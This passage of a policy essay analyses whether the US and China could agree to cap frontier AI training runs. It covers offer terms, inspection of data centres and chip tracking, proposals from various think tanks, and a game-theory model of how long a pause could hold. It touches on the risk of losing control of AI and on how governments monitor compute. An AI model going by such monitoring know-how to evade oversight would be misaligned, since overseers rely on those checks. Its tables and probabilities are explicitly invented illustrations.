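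CCTV's post also set two principles. The two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first prove that any rules bind its own companies, for example through outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second demand. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028, and the federal government has delayed releases of American models while leaving Chinese open models alone. None of these measures limits training, so Beijing could still say that it has seen no American restraint to match.

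### What the offer would have to say

An offer is a useful test if a willing government would probably answer it differently from an unwilling one. The invented example in this table shows what such an offer would need to contain.

| Element | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable limit | American companies train nothing larger than their largest run so far, and Chinese companies exceed their own largest run by no more than half | Each side can describe its existing plans as restraint |
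| A condition | The American limit starts only when the Chinese one does | China can gain by waiting |
| A deadline | China has 60 days to reply, and the limits last six months | Nobody can tell a slow answer from a refusal |
| Verification | Each side lists its large data centres and admits inspectors | Either side can accept and then cheat |
| A response to breach | Either side may resume training within a month of a confirmed violation | Cheating costs nothing even when inspectors find it |
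| Terms the weaker side could accept | The gap narrows, and the limits expire | A willing China would refuse as well |

It is hard to design an offer that limits China on terms it might accept. The obvious fair rule would cap training runs in both countries at the size of the largest American run. But Chinese companies probably could not reach that cap within six months, so Beijing could accept it without giving anything up, and its acceptance would reveal very little. Freezing both countries where they stand would constrain China, but it would also keep China in second place. The example is a compromise in which American companies stop growing their training runs, while Chinese companies grow theirs more slowly than they otherwise would.

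An expiry date might matter more to Beijing than the exact numbers. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that a slowdown now would limit China "just as its advantages become more clear". China is adding power plants much faster than the United States and can connect data centres to the grid without a political fight. It would lose little of this advantage under a six-month limit but could lose much of it under an open-ended one.

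### How inspectors could check a limit

Training is much easier to monitor than use, because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, therefore bases his plan for restraining AI on a limit to the computing power of a training run. Governments would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, where devices attached to the hardware would check that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden run. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and let rival countries inspect all of this. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt advanced AI, but he argues that even a slowdown would need largely the same measures.

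Such a list is feasible at present because a few factories make nearly all the best chips and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. It is harder to show a rival that the list is complete. Armed forces may have chips in secret facilities that they will not open to foreigners. Smuggled chips have no formal paperwork, and the Institute for Progress estimates that they provide about a fifth of China's computing power. By submitting an honest list, China would therefore be admitting that it has smuggled chips, and Washington would probably have to promise not to use the list to catch smugglers.

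A fixed limit on computing power also weakens with time, because developers learn to get the same result from less. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, or about 1.7 to 7.7 over six months. A six-month cap would still restrain developers considerably on the low estimate, but on the high one a company could keep to the cap and finish with a model that would have required nearly eight times as much computing power at the start.

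If nobody trusted the monitoring devices, governments could switch their chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. That would be easy to check but would stop people from using existing AI. A short test could instead use inspections of a few data centres and a list that each side's intelligence agencies could compare with what they already knew. This would be much less disruptive but would leave more room to cheat.

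### Proposals for getting to a deal

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for hostile countries to start cooperating without first negotiating a treaty. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond with a concession of its own choice. It keeps its weapons throughout and makes several such moves even if the first gets no response. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. They had been negotiating a ban for years, though, so the speech was not the only cause.

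Applied to AI, Osgood's method might begin with Washington postponing one large training run by a month and saying publicly that it would postpone another if China did something comparable. The United States would lose little if China ignored the offer. But small steps are easy to match, so a government that never intended to slow down might match the first few. China's responses would reveal its intentions only as the steps grew larger. Someone would also have to make clear that the steps were national policy, which nobody did when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in August and September.

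A first step could also be an exchange of information about data centres, in which each government told the other where its largest sites were, how many chips they held and how much electricity they used. This would not slow AI development, but it would give both sides a baseline for a later limit and some practice in checking each other's figures. Each would also be giving a military rival a list of targets, and China would risk more because it would have to disclose its smuggled chips. China could therefore refuse the exchange to avoid losing those chips, even if it would accept a limit on training.

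The Center for American Progress proposed five results for the September talks:

1. A direct line for urgent AI safety concerns.
2. A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require both countries to pace development.
3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.
4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on keeping AI under control.
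5. A statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control.

The governments agreed on the first and arranged further talks, though not specifically about pacing. None of the five is a limit, but the definition could become the trigger for one. It would have to be much more exact than the incident channel, which The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* compares to a telephone that nobody knows when to pick up. The think tank also wanted American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and then ask whether China was open to pacing. China could answer without committing to anything, but asking would carry almost no risk and could show which terms were worth putting in an offer. Exchanging safety research also carries little risk. If only the Americans published, Chinese developers might still use the research to make their models safer,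 which would benefit everyone.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, proposes a narrower arrangement in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026). Above a "competition floor", the United States would race as hard as it could and tighten its export controls, while below it the two countries would cooperate against runaway AI and the use of AI as a weapon. He had recently met Party advisers and the heads of AI laboratories in China, who complained about export controls and then asked to move the conversation from competition to managed risk. When he mentioned that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear cooperation, one of them replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." A Chinese official who thinks this way could expect China to lose ground gradually during a long negotiation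 with the United States.

Beall's floor would be easier to agree on than a slowdown because it does not limit how fast countries develop AI. For the same reason, China's acceptance of it would be only weak evidence that China would match a slowdown.

Simon Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject any deal that makes it permanently second, a refusal that Beall's plan avoids. They therefore want Washington to threaten to throttle China unless both countries slow down. If the threatened penalty were large enough, even a government that wanted to race would accept, so Washington would get Chinese restraint without learning whether Beijing was willing to reciprocate.

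Beijing probably would not believe a general threat to trade. Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to more than 147% in 2025, then backed down after China retaliated effectively, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. China has since become less dependent on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes. The Wire China's *Trump’s Board of Trade Move Signals the U.S. has Given Up* (2026) reports that by May Washington was moving towards managed trade and away from pressing China to change its economy. It also describes Washington's attempt in 1993 to make Japan accept numerical targets for American exports within ten months. Washington dropped the targets after eighteen months of talks and tariff threats, partly because other Asian countries sided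 with Japan and some American industries objected to the tariffs.

A threat limited to computing power would be more credible, because Chinese developers depend on American chips and cannot easily retaliate in kind. But Washington has already used part of this threat, by tightening its rules on remote access in November without asking for anything in return. It could now offer to relax those rules in exchange for a limit. It has less to gain from withholding the Nvidia H200, the best chip that China may buy under licence. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were ordering very few, according to The Straits Times.

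### How long an agreement could hold

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed the most ambitious deal. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of the best human experts, and start again in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, finds that such a pause becomes harder to sustain with time even if neither side cheats.

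Gan's model starts with a country six months behind the leader. In a simple version, about 80% of the follower's progress comes from drafting behind the leader and 20% from its own research. While the leader keeps moving, the follower makes a month of progress each month. When the leader stops, the follower's own research still adds 0.2 months of progress per month, but drafting adds less and less because there is less left to learn. It adds 0.8 at first, 0.4 once the gap has halved, and almost nothing near the end. The time to catch up is ln(1 + u)/δ, where u is the ratio of drafting to own research when the leader stops and δ is the share of the remaining gap that drafting closes each month. With u at 3.9 and δ at 0.133, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. Gan took the 12 months from a judgement by the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to the share of drafting,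 so the model shows how catching up could take 12 months but does not confirm that it would.

Then both countries pause. The gap in capability stays the same, but Gan assumes that they go on installing chips and that their computing power doubles every six months. The later a country secretly resumes development, the faster it can move. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader in secret. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and restart.

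Whether cheating pays depends on four values, which are the same for both countries:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other side does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both sides keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| Both sides race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other side advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both countries would race. With inspections, a country caught cheating in time ends up in a race worth 1.0. If q is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) on average, which equals the 2.5 from cooperation when q is about 32%. Fairly weak inspections can therefore deter cheating, but at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

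As the time available shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the chance of discovery at 32%. Gan measures their effort as m, the average number of findings per month while someone is cheating. The chance of a finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so m has to be at least 0.383/w. That is 0.032 at the start and 0.067 after two years. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that level, inspectors need at least 6.9 months, and after month 18.9 they have less. From then on, both countries would rather race than accept the inspections the agreement needs.

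The table gives the last month in which the agreement holds for different monitoring costs and delays in restarting.

| Cost of monitoring | Restart at once | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As assumed | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never holds | Never holds | Never holds |

The planned pause in this example lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up, so the model no longer applies. Cheaper monitoring could therefore sustain the agreement for almost the whole pause, but Plan A's five-year pause would need further measures. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it, cooperation would be safer and worth paying more for. The agreement would then hold until month 25.5 at the original monitoring cost. Limiting new chips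 should help too, because their growth shortens the warning time. When Gan assumes that computing power doubles every three months, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months.

In the model, an agreement is also less durable if the follower expects to stay in second place. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over AI's future. If the leader instead expects 60% and the follower 40%, the follower gains less by cooperating and more by cheating, and the agreement holds for only 2.9 months. But an agreement can also fail if the rivals are too similar. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement could not begin at the assumed cost of monitoring.

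Washington could lengthen its warning time by reducing what China learns from American models. Halving it would raise the catch-up time from 12 months to nearly 15. But Beijing objects to such measures, so a step that made the agreement easier to enforce might also stop China from signing it.

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and in the model being overtaken for a while is decisive, although the leader would still reach the top level of AI first in his own scenario. The result also depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in that scenario, a country that discovers cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join the race. During that time its threat to restart is empty, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Under most of these changes,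 a frozen gap in capability still does not give a constant amount of warning, so a negotiator should not assume that inspections adequate in the first year will be adequate in the second.

### Why neither government has made an offer

The simplest explanation is that neither leadership wants a slowdown. Sam Altman told Fortune in September that a deal on AI safety could win Trump and Xi the Nobel Peace Prize. The following Monday, Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, and China's Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he explains that the United States is ahead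 but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A slowdown would therefore require the United States to give up its lead and China to give up a chance to overtake it.

Doubt that the other side would accept makes a government even less likely to make an offer. Suppose a government would gain G from an accepted deal and lose L, through embarrassment at home, from a rejected offer. The offer is worth making if the chance of acceptance is above L / (L + G). If L is 1, a government that wants the deal badly, with G at 5, needs a chance of about 17%, while one that hardly wants it, with G at 0.5, needs about 67%. Pessimism about China therefore cannot fully explain the American silence. An administration that greatly feared AI would make the offer even if it thought China would probably refuse. The belief that "the Chinese won't pause" is a convenient reason not to ask for an administration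 that lacks that fear.

A government that makes no offer gets no response that could change its mind. Bessent predicts that China would refuse, so Washington makes no offer. Beijing then concludes that talk of slowing down is meant for China alone. It asks the United States to restrain its own companies first, which officials in Washington can take as more evidence that China won't pause. Both governments could behave this way for years, whether both would accept a fair limit or neither would.

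China could break this circle more easily than the United States could. As long as Trump refuses to slow down, Beijing could propose an equal, inspected limit with little risk of having to keep to it, and the offer would embarrass Washington. It is therefore a little surprising that no such proposal has appeared. Perhaps Beijing fears that a later president would accept, or does not want its own companies to think that slowing down is respectable. Reluctance to admit foreign inspectors might be enough to explain it. The absence of an offer is weak evidence that China is unwilling to match Western restraint, but it is better evidence than China's failure to slow down unilaterally, because making an offer would require China to give up much less.

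American politics has also made the terms harder to offer. A president who proposed relaxing chip rules in exchange for a Chinese limit would now look weak on an issue that angers both parties.

Other governments could propose terms so that neither power had to go first. In September, 22 political leaders called for the United Nations to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and bring countries together when AI systems crossed capability thresholds. According to The Tribune, neither the United States nor China signed.

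### The case against making the offer

The greatest danger is that China would accept and cheat. In the simple version of Gan's model, if the United States stopped for six months while China secretly continued at full speed, a six-month American lead would shrink to just under two months. If inspectors discovered the cheating after two months and American companies resumed work at once, the lead would still be a little over four months. The loss therefore depends mainly on how quickly the United States could detect a breach and respond. The response might be delayed if a politician who had announced the agreement as a triumph was slow to admit that it had failed.

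A shorter test would be less risky but also less informative. If American companies worked at half speed for three months, they would lose at most about a month and a half of progress. But a Chinese company that releases a major model every six months could go three months without a large training run and not sacrifice much, so a government unwilling to match Western restraint might still accept the offer and even comply. Acceptance would be persuasive only if the limit lasted long enough to disrupt something Chinese developers had planned.

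Gan cites the scholars Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control agreements are rare because the openness needed to check compliance can endanger a country. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, which would help a rival copy them. Gan's model leaves out this risk, so it may make agreements look easier to reach than they are.

Another objection is that a short agreement adds little to stopping alone. In Gan's scenario, a one-year American pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a one-year pause by both countries lowers it to 27%. The agreement is more valuable because it allows a longer pause. A joint pause of two years lowers the chance to 7%. But this holds only if the first country to reach the most advanced AI can then make everyone safe. If it can't, two years of joint restraint leave the risk at 79%.

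Waiting for better conditions is also risky. Barnett warns that chips will spread, that training will need fewer of them, and that AI able to do its own research would make limits far harder to enforce. He thinks some of these changes are almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, an offer that would be difficult to verify in 2027 could be useless a few years later. This argument is strongest for preparations such as tracking chips and agreeing on how to count them, because they keep the option of a limit open without giving up any of the lead.

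### What each answer would show

The official from the earlier example thinks there is a 30% chance that China is willing to accept and keep a comparable limit. The table shows how that estimate would change after each possible answer to an offer with all six elements. The likelihoods are again invented.

| China's answer | Likelihood if willing | Likelihood if unwilling | Belief after starting at 30% |
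|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts, including inspections | 25% | 5% | 68% |
| Proposes a different defined limit | 40% | 15% | 53% |
| Refuses | 15% | 40% | 14% |
| Says nothing definite by the deadline | 20% | 40% | 18% |

Acceptance is strong evidence here because an unwilling government would seldom let inspectors into its data centres. If the offer required only a promise, an unwilling government might accept 20% of the time, and the official's belief would rise to just 35%. The first inspections would provide further evidence. Suppose a willing China keeps to the limit for six months 95% of the time, and an unwilling one that has accepted does so 30% of the time. Six months of verified compliance would then raise the official's belief from 68% to about 87%.

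A refusal counts heavily against China only if the terms were fair. If Washington insisted on keeping every export control and freezing the gap, a willing government might refuse 35% of the time, and the official's belief would fall only to 27%. American officials who expect a refusal therefore have to avoid writing an offer that guarantees one, because they could say they had asked but would learn almost nothing from the answer.

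A counter-offer might be the most useful answer, since it would show what China wants. If China asked for more chips in return for accepting an inspected limit, that would suggest it objects more to being in second place than to slowing down. But a government that doesn't want a deal can also ask for something it knows Washington will reject. The United States could test whether the counter-offer was sincere by accepting part of it and seeing whether China made new demands, as it did when it changed its conditions for nuclear talks in the 1980s.

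Silence would be the hardest response to interpret, and a vague statement in favour of openness and human control would be no clearer. A deadline helps only if both sides know who is supposed to reply and in what form.
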